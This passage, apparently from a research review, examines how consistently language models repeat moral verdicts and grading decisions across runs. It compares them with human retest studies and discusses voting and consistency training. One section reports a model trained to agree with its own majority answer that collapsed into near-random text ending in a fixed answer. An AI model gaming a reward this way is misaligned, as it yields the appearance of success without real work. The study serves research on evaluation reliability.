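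These figures don't show how often the model changed its position. Gemini answered all four checkable questions correctly in all 30 runs, yet their instability ranged from 0.063 to 0.187, presumably because the methods or the phrasing varied. A question on which the conclusion never changed can therefore score 0.187, slightly above the 0.181 for free will. The philosophical answers might not have changed sides at all. (The paper describes the three groups as not overlapping, but these two scores do.)

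The gap between experience and philosophy is larger and statistically significant (p = 0.007). But only the questions about experience followed a priming turn, in which the model had to focus on its own processing. The model wrote a new reply to that turn in every conversation, so the 30 prompts were no longer identical when it reached the question. Putting the same priming turn before the free-will question would show how much of the gap the priming explains. The amount of variation in such self-reports doesn't show whether they deserve trust.

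For the question of what reasoning does to stability, the five surveys together offer surprisingly little:

| Survey | Runs per question | Reasoning | Comparison of stability with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 3, or 15 for 200 posts | none before the verdict in repeated runs | no |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 10 | on and off in seven models | possible from their data, but they give no analysis |
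| *Worldviews in Large Language Models* | 10 | off | no |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | not stated | no |
| Balani and Panda | 30 | not stated | no |

### People asked the same question again

People's moral judgments can also change when a survey is repeated. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, once and then again 6 to 8 days later. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" at the midpoint.

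About half the ratings (49%) had changed a week later, by an average of nearly two points. About 14% crossed the midpoint and another 11% moved onto or off it, so a quarter of the ratings were no longer on the same side. More than half the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, but few did so on more than two.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, and it has the same weakness as alpha. The dilemma about killing a healthy patient for organs had the fewest changed ratings (30%) and the fewest reversals (8%), yet its correlation was only 0.61. This is probably because most people gave it similar ratings, and when ratings vary little between people, even small changes can lower the correlation.

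On the footbridge dilemma, people stayed on the same side, or stayed neutral, about 78% of the time. In Himmelreich's tests of it, two runs of the same model agreed 96% of the time without reasoning and 55% with reasoning. The human figure falls between these, but the comparison is loose because the third option for models was a refusal or an unclear answer, while for people it was a rating of "neither".

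Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round to test whether people had changed their answers because they had thought again. Nearly half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them in the meantime, but only 16% reported changing their minds as a result, and they accounted for only 17% of the changed ratings between the first two rounds. People who had changed a rating once also had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas a change made for a good reason should last. We would expect this pattern if some people were close to the point of switching ratings on some dilemmas.

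Reflective people were not clearly more consistent either. People who enjoy effortful thinking reversed their judgments slightly more often, while those who did well on trick arithmetic questions did so slightly less often. Both effects were weak, and the short questionnaire measuring enjoyment of effortful thinking was not very reliable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the better test of ambiguity. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. For the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average flip rate on these repeated choices ranged from 6% to 20%.

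The repeated choices differed in how many trade-offs they involved. In the easiest pair, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest pair the facts were split four to four. People answered significantly more consistently on the easy choices.

To measure difficulty for each person individually, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight, β, the person gave each fact F:

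ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

The choice gets harder as the sum approaches zero. At a sum of 3, the person picks patient A 95% of the time and two independent answers differ 9% of the time. At 0.5, the person picks A 62% of the time and two answers differ 47% of the time. These percentages follow the same S-shaped curve that Huang fitted to models.

The weights came from the choices that were not repeated, and the resulting measure of difficulty predicted instability on the repeated choices well. This avoids the circularity of using a model's entropy to predict its own instability. The same method would work for a language model. Researchers could fit the weights with reasoning off and then on, to see whether reasoning moves the model away from its tipping points or only makes it more decisive near them.

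### Why a person's second answer is not a fresh run

A model starts every run from the same state, unless the company has changed something in between. A person surveyed repeatedly may be tired, in a different mood, or using a shortcut picked up in earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts, with some participants taking fewer facts into account as the sessions went on.

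The formula for comparing two modes also works for comparing a person's answers from two different weeks, with p and q as the person's chances of saying "yes" in each week, as long as the answers are independent. The extra disagreement, (p − q)², then measures the real change of mind. It is zero for an unchanged model, but in the kidney study it was not zero for everyone. When the researchers fitted separate weights to each session, the predictions from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

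Repeated answers may not be independent if people remember what they said before. People tend to regard an unexplained change of moral view as a fault, so someone who remembers last week's answer may repeat it to be consistent. A high retest score can therefore reflect memory as much as firm conviction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to prevent this by changing the characters' names between the first two rounds, and Keswani and colleagues by shuffling the order of the facts and the sides on which the patients appeared. These changes mean that the second question is not quite identical to the first, so some of the instability may be sensitivity to presentation.

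People can reflect between surveys. Someone who reverses their judgment after thinking more about the footbridge dilemma may have improved it, and philosophers generally count that in the person's favour. A reasoning model reflects only within a run. If it finds a decisive objection in one run, the next starts without that objection and may never reach it. The second of two conflicting verdicts therefore isn't a revision of the first, even when both rest on reasons.

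The closest human equivalent in either study to a fresh run of a model is a participant seeing the same kidney choice again within one session, with little time to change their mind. The participant may still have made dozens of other choices in between.

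## Graders asked to mark the same work again

An examiner who marks the same essay twice should give it the same mark, and we can test language models that grade work in the same way. Developers use these graders to rank new models, pick the best of several answers and supply rewards during training. Some education software uses them to mark students' essays.

Graders mostly work in one of two ways. In *absolute scoring*, the grader gives one piece of work a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two pieces, sometimes with the option of a tie. Absolute marks let us compare one piece with thousands of others, provided the grader keeps to a single standard. Pairwise verdicts need no fixed standard, but they can depend on which piece comes first, and they often force a choice between pieces that are almost equally good.

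The same grader can give one response a higher mark but choose the other in a direct comparison. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models grade responses both ways. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent across the two formats. Its marks and direct comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs when the responses came from models of very different ability, but on only 42% when the responses were close in quality.

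Human marks are an unreliable substitute for an answer key, so when a grader's mark differs from the human one, we can't be sure which is wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated agreement among expert markers of news summaries and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 on factual accuracy, but only 0.40 on whether a summary covered the important points. Between experts and crowd workers, alpha was no higher than 0.25 on any quality.

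### Three runs on summaries and conversations

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as graders, three times each, with the same prompt and settings, including a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models labelled each of about 5,200 summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article it summarized. In another, they compared 761 pairs of conversations with two AI assistants and picked the better assistant or declared a tie.

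| Grader | Alpha on summaries | Alpha on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

If the two labels for summaries were about equally common, these alphas would mean two runs agreed 66% of the time for Llama, 81% for the DeepSeek model and 89% for Qwen3, compared with 50% for random labeling. These labels are the easier kind to repeat, because a reader can check most of them against the article.

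The conversations were harder. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of them. When three runs don't all match, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs of Qwen3 must have disagreed on at least 26% of the conversations.

The ranking may not be due to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are reasoning models and Llama 3.1 is not, but different companies also trained them at different times. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that newer and larger models are more consistent. Size is a poor explanation, since Llama was less consistent than Qwen3 despite having 70 billion parameters to Qwen3's 32 billion. The prompt for conversations asked every grader to explain its verdict before giving it, and Llama was still the least consistent.

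The ranking did not hold for every quality either. When the graders scored summaries from 1 to 5, the two reasoning models had high alpha for coherence and factual consistency. All three graders had low alpha for fluency, though Llama's was the highest. This may be because nearly every summary was grammatical, since alpha falls when marks bunch together. Haldar and Hockenmaier report only alpha for these scores, so it is hard to tell how often the marks changed.

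### Fifty votes on closely matched pairs

Yagubyan used far fewer items and far more runs. The test had 29 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and ethics, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The responses were close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two graders that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1.

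The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few pairs were near that average. The median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every run on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each grader had a flip rate above 20% on 8 pairs. The highest was 56%, which means the most common verdict appeared in only 22 of the 50 runs, and some of the other runs were ties.

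The two graders were also inconsistent on different subjects. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 0% and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 27%. On the three reasoning questions, the figures were 11% and 32%, and on coding they were 39% and 22%. With two or three questions per subject, these differences could easily come from the particular questions used, but they suggest that one grader can give consistent verdicts on a pair when another does not.

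All these flip rates may be too high, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with ten runs per pair, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one of GPT-4.1-mini's pairs still reached 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. If the order was still shuffled in this test, the shuffling is a simpler explanation, because a grader that always picked the first response would have a flip rate of about 50% even with no randomness in the model.

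Yagubyan also calculated how many votes it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50 runs. Averaged over all pairs, a single vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. The last few points take so many votes because the pairs differ in how often their verdicts flip. Many pairs needed only one vote, but a pair that splits 60 to 40 gets its usual verdict from only 75% of 11-vote majorities. If every pair had a flip rate of 13.6%, a majority of three would already match the usual verdict 95% of the time.

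On the 15 pairs with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes fell short of 95%. Some of these pairs may not have a stable winner. If 50 runs split 26 to 24, another 50 would be only slightly more likely than not to produce the same winner. These figures don't measure whether voting improves the grades.

The same graders gave each response 50 absolute marks. Repeated marks for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two responses to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If marks are normally distributed and the gap is 0.36, one new mark for each response would favour the one with the higher average only about two times in three. A ranking based on one mark each would therefore often reverse if the grader marked both responses again.

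### Essays with steady marks and different standards

Graders look far more reliable in a newer, much larger test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English school essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Each grader marked every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7.

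The measure of repeatability was *dependability*. For one grader, in the notation used earlier for the intraclass correlation, the dependability of an average of k marks is

φ(k) = V(works) / [V(works) + V(residual) / k]

A dependability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the marks comes from differences between essays and 20% from chance. Averaging two runs would raise a grader's dependability from 0.70 to 0.82.

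On the Brazilian essays, nine of the 12 graders reached 0.80 with a single run. The other three, all Amazon models, needed two. Repeated marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, averaged across the graders, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

This looks much better than Yagubyan's results, where the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the improvement comes from the essays' wider range of quality. The scatter was only somewhat smaller, at about 4% of the scale for the essays and 7% for Yagubyan's responses, and some of the noise in the essay totals cancelled out because each was the sum of five marks. But the real differences between essays were nearly three times as large as the scatter, while Yagubyan's responses were nearly all good and differed by only about as much as the scatter. A grader that looks dependable on essays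 of mixed quality may therefore still be unable to rank the best ten.

Each grader gave similar marks when asked again, but some were much harsher than others. Their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above (Llama 3.3 70B). On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient grader was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. Two trained human markers of the same essays differed on average by 1% or less.

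The usual check on a grader is its correlation with human marks, which doesn't measure how harsh or lenient the grader is. Subtracting 200 points from every essay's mark would leave the correlation unchanged. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

With human marks as a reference, we can fill in the unknown term in the earlier formula for average squared error. The average of three marks from Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically missed the human mark by 243 points, or about 59,000 when squared. The grader's overall harshness, 189 points, accounts for about 60% of that squared error. Chance variation between runs accounts for about 1%, if this grader's scatter is typical of the panel. The rest is disagreement about particular essays, some of which must come from errors in the human marks. Averaging an unlimited number of marks would reduce the typical miss from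 243 points to about 242.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human mark but failed under the one from Amazon's Nova Lite. Students who asked for a re-mark from the same model would usually have failed again. In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how harsh Nova Lite was and corrected for it. This cut the share of essays wrongly failed to 10%, but another 16% were now wrongly passed.

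A new version of a model can mark to a different standard. Marks fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, three times the scatter between repeated marks from one grader. A school that switched versions between two terms would see its students' marks drop even if their writing hadn't changed. Lowering the temperature to 0 made some graders almost perfectly repeatable, but it moved no grader's average mark by more than 9 points, so it doesn't correct a difference in standard.

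Sunkavalli limited each reply to 100 tokens, which left room for little more than the marks. The replies were close to direct answers, so we can't tell from the audit how reasoning would have affected the results.

### Graders with more and less reasoning

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran one comparison that isolates prompted reasoning. Their standard prompt for the 5,200 summaries asked for a single number, 0 or 1, and a second version told the graders to think step by step first. Llama's alpha was 0.326 with the first prompt and 0.322 with the second. The other two graders' alphas barely changed either, but those graders already reason before answering, so the instruction added less.

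Llama's result is useful because the model, summaries and settings stayed the same, and each prompt had its own repeated runs. It also fits one reading of the study by Wang and colleagues, that explanations make a grader more decisive but not more stable across runs. However, nobody measured Llama's certainty after each explanation.

Feng and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning too, but they measured a different kind of consistency. Their test, called SAGE, has 650 questions with six responses each. The grader compares all 15 pairs of responses to a question twice, with the order reversed the second time. Let y(A, B) be 1 if the grader prefers A when A comes first, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 for a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent if

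y(A, B) ≠ −y(B, A)

The easy version of SAGE uses responses from six models that range from weak to strong. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six responses, so they are much closer in quality. Graders normally wrote an explanation before each verdict. The table gives the share of inconsistent pairs for five of the 13 models.

| Grader | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
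| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 15.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% |

People were inconsistent on 14.5% of a sample of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures can't be fairly compared with the models' figures. Each model judged both orders of a pair, but a different person judged each order, so the human figures also include disagreement between people.

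When Feng and colleagues told the graders to give a verdict with no explanation, most became less consistent on both versions. On hard pairs, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, which would take its share of inconsistent pairs from 41% to about 63%. DeepSeek-V3 did not get worse on hard pairs and may have improved. In a separate test, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as its effort setting rose from low to high, though Feng and colleagues call the gain minor.

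A change as large as Qwen3-30B's is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Feng and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with the same model, the share of inconsistent pairs varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point. We'd expect an average over nearly 10,000 pairs to vary that little even if the individual verdicts were unstable.

Feng and colleagues also had a grader judge 800 pairs 20 times each, using identical prompts. About 97% of its verdicts matched the most common one for that pair, so two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time. If the grader was typical, most of the inconsistency on hard pairs comes from reversing the order rather than from chance. Explanations often reduced presentation flips, but we don't know whether they also reduced variation between identical runs, because Feng and colleagues don't compare repeated runs with and without them. They also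 don't name the grader.

GPT-5's absolute scores became less repeatable with more reasoning. It rated 30 ideas for reviving the household landline telephone on their novelty, relevance, specificity and workability, each from 1 to 7, under instructions to be strict, neutral or lenient. Exact matches between its repeated ratings were most common at minimal effort, the lowest of four levels (minimal, low, medium and high). The model and prompts were the same at every level, so this is a direct comparison of effort levels. But it was only a preliminary check on one set of ideas, and an exact match is a crude measure, because GPT-5's ratings would also match often if it gave most ideas the same mark at minimal effort, and such ratings would be of little use.

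| Grader | Task | Change in reasoning | What the test repeated | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Label summaries 0 or 1 | Number only → step by step | Identical prompt | No change |
| Qwen3-30B | Compare close pairs | No explanation → explanation | Same pair, order reversed | More consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Compare close pairs | No explanation → explanation | Same pair, order reversed | No gain, perhaps a loss |
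| gpt-oss-120b | Compare pairs | Low → high effort | Same pair, order reversed | Somewhat more consistent |
| GPT-5 | Rate ideas from 1 to 7 | Minimal → higher effort | Identical prompt | Less consistent |

### Why the results differ

Some of these results may not conflict, because repeating the prompt and reversing the order of the responses can lead to opposite conclusions about whether reasoning makes a grader more reliable. Suppose that a grader answering directly always picks whichever response comes first. Its verdict changes every time we reverse the order but never when we repeat the prompt. Now suppose that reasoning makes it ignore the order and pick response A 80% of the time. Two runs of an identical prompt then agree only 68% of the time, down from 100%, while the share of inconsistent pairs on a test like SAGE falls from 100% to 32%. The grader is better with reasoning, but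 anyone who only repeated the prompt would conclude that reasoning had made it less reliable.

The scale also affects how often runs match. Suppose a grader's impression of an idea varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the ideas are spread evenly in quality from 1 to 7. If the grader rounds to a whole mark, two runs match about 66% of the time. If it grades pass or fail, with the cutoff in the middle, they match about 94% of the time, because few ideas are close enough to the cutoff for the variation to change the result. A little extra variation from reasoning could therefore be obvious in GPT-5's seven-point ratings and almost invisible in labels of 0 or 1. But Llama's labels varied far more than this, so the scale can't be the whole explanation.

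Reasoning probably helps graders more when the pieces differ clearly in quality. If one response contains a mistake, a careful grader may find it, and the comparison is no longer close. This would explain why explanations helped most graders on SAGE's easy pairs. Similarly, in the scenes with the dog and the e-book reader, reasoning could bring out a fact that settled the matter. Two good responses from the same model may have no such difference, so a grader could argue for either one, depending on which qualities its trace happens to mention. A grader could likewise argue either way about how novel an idea for a telephone is.

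Feng and colleagues found some support for this role of shifting criteria. When they had a grader write one list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of responses, the share of inconsistent pairs fell by 16%. So part of the inconsistency seems to come from graders judging by different standards each time, but most of it remained when the standards were fixed.

DeepSeek-V3 was no less consistent on hard pairs when it stopped explaining its verdicts, but Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, became much less consistent. A strong model may detect the relevant differences without writing them down. That can't be the only factor, because when both models explained their verdicts, they were about equally consistent on easy pairs and Qwen3-30B was more consistent on hard ones.

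None of these tests varied reasoning, order and run separately with the same grader. Yagubyan had enough runs but didn't separate the effect of order from chance, and used graders that don't reason. Feng and colleagues controlled the order but didn't publish repeats of identical prompts for each level of reasoning. Combining the two designs would take fairly few judgments. With 100 pairs, two orders, two levels of reasoning effort and ten runs per combination, a grader would make 4,000 judgments, about a fifth of the 19,500 in one full run of SAGE.

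## Making answers more stable by voting or training

A developer whose grader keeps changing its verdict can run it several times and keep the most common answer, or train the model so that its answers vary less. Voting makes the verdict steadier, but not necessarily better. In Yagubyan's test, 11 votes matched the usual verdict 95% of the time.

### When voting makes answers better

Majority voting takes N runs and returns

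ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if run i gave answer y and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard example from school mathematics. Google's PaLM-540B, an older model, solved 56.5% of the problems with one reasoning trace each and 74.4% with a vote over 40.

Voting removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that every run repeats. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each item, a majority of seven runs is right 97% of the time. If it is instead right in every run on 80% of the items and wrong in every run on the rest, the majority is still right 80% of the time, however many runs vote. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, a majority of seven runs gives it 71% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the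 right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs a majority.

Recent models often repeat their errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five runs on each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on only 18 questions. When a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

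Votes from different models can help where one model's repeated votes don't. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition. Picking its own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and picking the solution that other models' answers supported was right 56.7% of the time. But different models also share errors. If the errors of N graders have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent graders they are worth is

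n_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate graders tested, and ten graders with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

This arithmetic doesn't measure the value of a vote when there is no correct answer. If the resort guest's model answers "yes" in 80% of runs, two majority votes of 11 runs each would give the same advice 98% of the time, but the guest would almost certainly not learn that one run in five answers "no". Reporting the split would be more useful than reporting the winner. For numerical marks, an average keeps some information from the less common scores that a vote discards. Wang and colleagues found that the average of a grader's score distribution matched the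 reference judgments better than the most probable score did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

### Seven votes on students' explanations

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested voting on work that schools need to mark. Khan Academy, the education nonprofit where Frohn works, has an assessment in which students answer a mathematics question and then explain their thinking to an AI assistant. Frohn sampled 900 of these conversations, 300 for each of three questions. Three trained people marked each conversation on two or three criteria that the student either met or didn't. Their majority verdict on each criterion served as the reference, giving 2,100 reference verdicts.

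Four models released between December 2025 and March 2026 then marked the same criteria, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They still wrote up to 25 words of explanation before each verdict. The table gives agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Grader | Agreement with itself, seven runs | With humans, temperature 0 | With humans, one vote at temperature 1 | With humans, seven votes at temperature 1 |
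|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Increasing the number of votes from one to seven did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.38). The graders' verdicts changed so rarely between runs that voting had little to correct. When there are two possible verdicts, two runs can disagree at most (1 − κ)/2 of the time, and voting can't change a larger share of verdicts than that, which is about 6% for Nano and under 2% for Gemini. Yet Frohn's regression implies that a typical grader differed from the human verdict on roughly one criterion in ten, so most of Gemini's disagreements with the human verdicts must have recurred in nearly every run. Some of these may be human errors, since agreement between the human markers ranged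 from 0.66 to 0.91 depending on the criterion.

Voting did help Haldar and Hockenmaier's graders, whose answers varied much more from run to run. Each grader's score was the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Taking the majority of three runs raised this score from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. These graders made more random errors that a vote could remove, and their task mostly had right answers.

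Setting the temperature to 0 is a cheaper way to get repeatable verdicts, but it didn't improve their quality in either study. Haldar and Hockenmaier's graders scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run. In Frohn's test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini barely changed, but Nano's agreement with the human markers was only 0.56 at temperature 0, compared with 0.75 at temperature 1. This is strange because Nano's runs at temperature 1 nearly always matched one another, so temperature 0 should have produced nearly the same verdicts. Frohn doesn't explain the gap, and a second batch at temperature 0 would show whether something else had changed between the two conditions.

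### More reasoning effort, with stability unmeasured

In a separate test, Frohn varied reasoning effort and took one verdict per criterion at temperature 1. Agreement with the human markers was as follows:

| Grader | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
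| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | not available | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Accuracy rose with reasoning effort overall (p < 0.001), but all of GPT-5.4's gain came at the first increase in effort, Flash gained at medium, and the two small GPT models did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Each row compares one model with itself, so these differences are effects of the effort setting.

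Frohn left the higher reasoning levels out of the repeat test to avoid the cost and delay, so nobody knows how often GPT-5.4 repeats its verdicts at high effort. The verdicts could have become more or less stable as accuracy rose. If reasoning makes them vary more, voting might help more at high effort than it did in the test without reasoning.

### Exact repetition and human ratings

A grader can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows this with two small graders that run on a personal computer. GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. The two graders, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are non-reasoning models, and each scored every response three times with the same instructions.

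| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score above the human one | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama repeated its scores more often, and they were further from the human scores. On the mathematics questions, its scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the human scores, so they were almost unrelated to which answers people thought were better. Averaging Llama's three scores could hardly help, because they were identical for 97% of the responses.

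The difference in correlation between the two graders is within the margin of error, but the difference in distance is not. With only two graders, the reversed order could easily be a coincidence and doesn't suggest that repeatable graders are generally worse. Tiwari doesn't give the temperature, and a low one would produce matching scores from almost any grader. The human scores are also unusually uniform, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two people. Still, one grader gave the same mark 97 times in 100 and missed by 28 points, which clearly shows that repeatability can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

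### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can make a model's answers more or less stable. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the responses into incompatible positions. When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version fine-tuned to write insecure code claimed five incompatible identities. Graham and colleagues then added written-out reasoning to the training data for three such models. This reduced the entropy of their positions by 0.2 to 0.5 bits, but they remained less stable than ordinary models. Mixing unrelated, harmless data into the training of two other models restored normal stability.

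A more direct method is to make agreement itself the goal. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the majority:

r(y) = 1[answer(y) = majority answer]

On two of three training sets, the model improved about as much without an answer key as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set, accuracy on new problems rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

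Giving the same answer to every question is the best possible strategy under this reward, since the model then always agrees with itself. Its flip rate is 0, but its Krippendorff's alpha is undefined because expected disagreement is also zero and the formula divides by it. Researchers who train for stability therefore have a warning sign that is easy to check, which is little variation in answers across different questions.

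It may seem odd that this training ever works, since the majority answer is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems. If the errors differ from problem to problem, they push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel. For example, if a random fraction ε of the rewards is reversed, the expected adjustment is

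(1 − 2ε) × the adjustment from correct rewards

so with 30% of rewards reversed, the model still moves in the right direction, at 40% of the speed. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards by a rule that was the same for every problem, the direction was lost. They expect self-agreement to fail as a reward where errors are shared, as with a common misconception.

By that reasoning, rewarding the majority answer seems likely to work badly on moral questions. If a model tends to side with whoever is telling the story, its majority verdicts will reflect that tendency across many dilemmas, and rewarding the majority would strengthen it. This is a prediction, since Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics.

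### Training a model to win moral arguments

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a reward based on the quality of moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, started from the premise that a model which argues well is more likely to judge well. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, as follows:

1. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, among them *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. It also wrote out the situation and the two competing duties as logical formulas. A program checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but not both together, and 156 dilemmas passed.
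2. The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks in turn, writing eight arguments each time. Every argument had to stick to its assigned framework, a restriction that lowered accuracy in one of Huang and colleagues' tests.
3. The same model then acted as the grader. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, 56 comparisons in total, and chose the better argument overall. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
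4. A statistical model turned the wins and ties into a strength s for each argument. Under this model, argument i beats argument j with probability e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)), where a ν above 1 leaves room for ties. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong arguments tie 20% of the time.
5. After a penalty for length, training made arguments that scored above the average of the other seven more likely, and the rest less likely. It adjusted only the visible argument directly, not the reasoning trace before it.

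The reward depended on how the grader judged the arguments, never on whether the verdict was correct or the same from run to run. The grader's judgment was reasonable. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, the untrained model picked the one people preferred 78.5% of the time when it made a consistent choice.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on: the 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, and 709 fables for which the model had to pick the right moral from five options. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to suit each test.

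| Measure | Before training | After training | Four worked examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

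Training cut presentation flips by more than half and made the advice much more direct. But the model remained just as likely to side with both parties to the same quarrel, where at least one of its answers must be wrong. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8).

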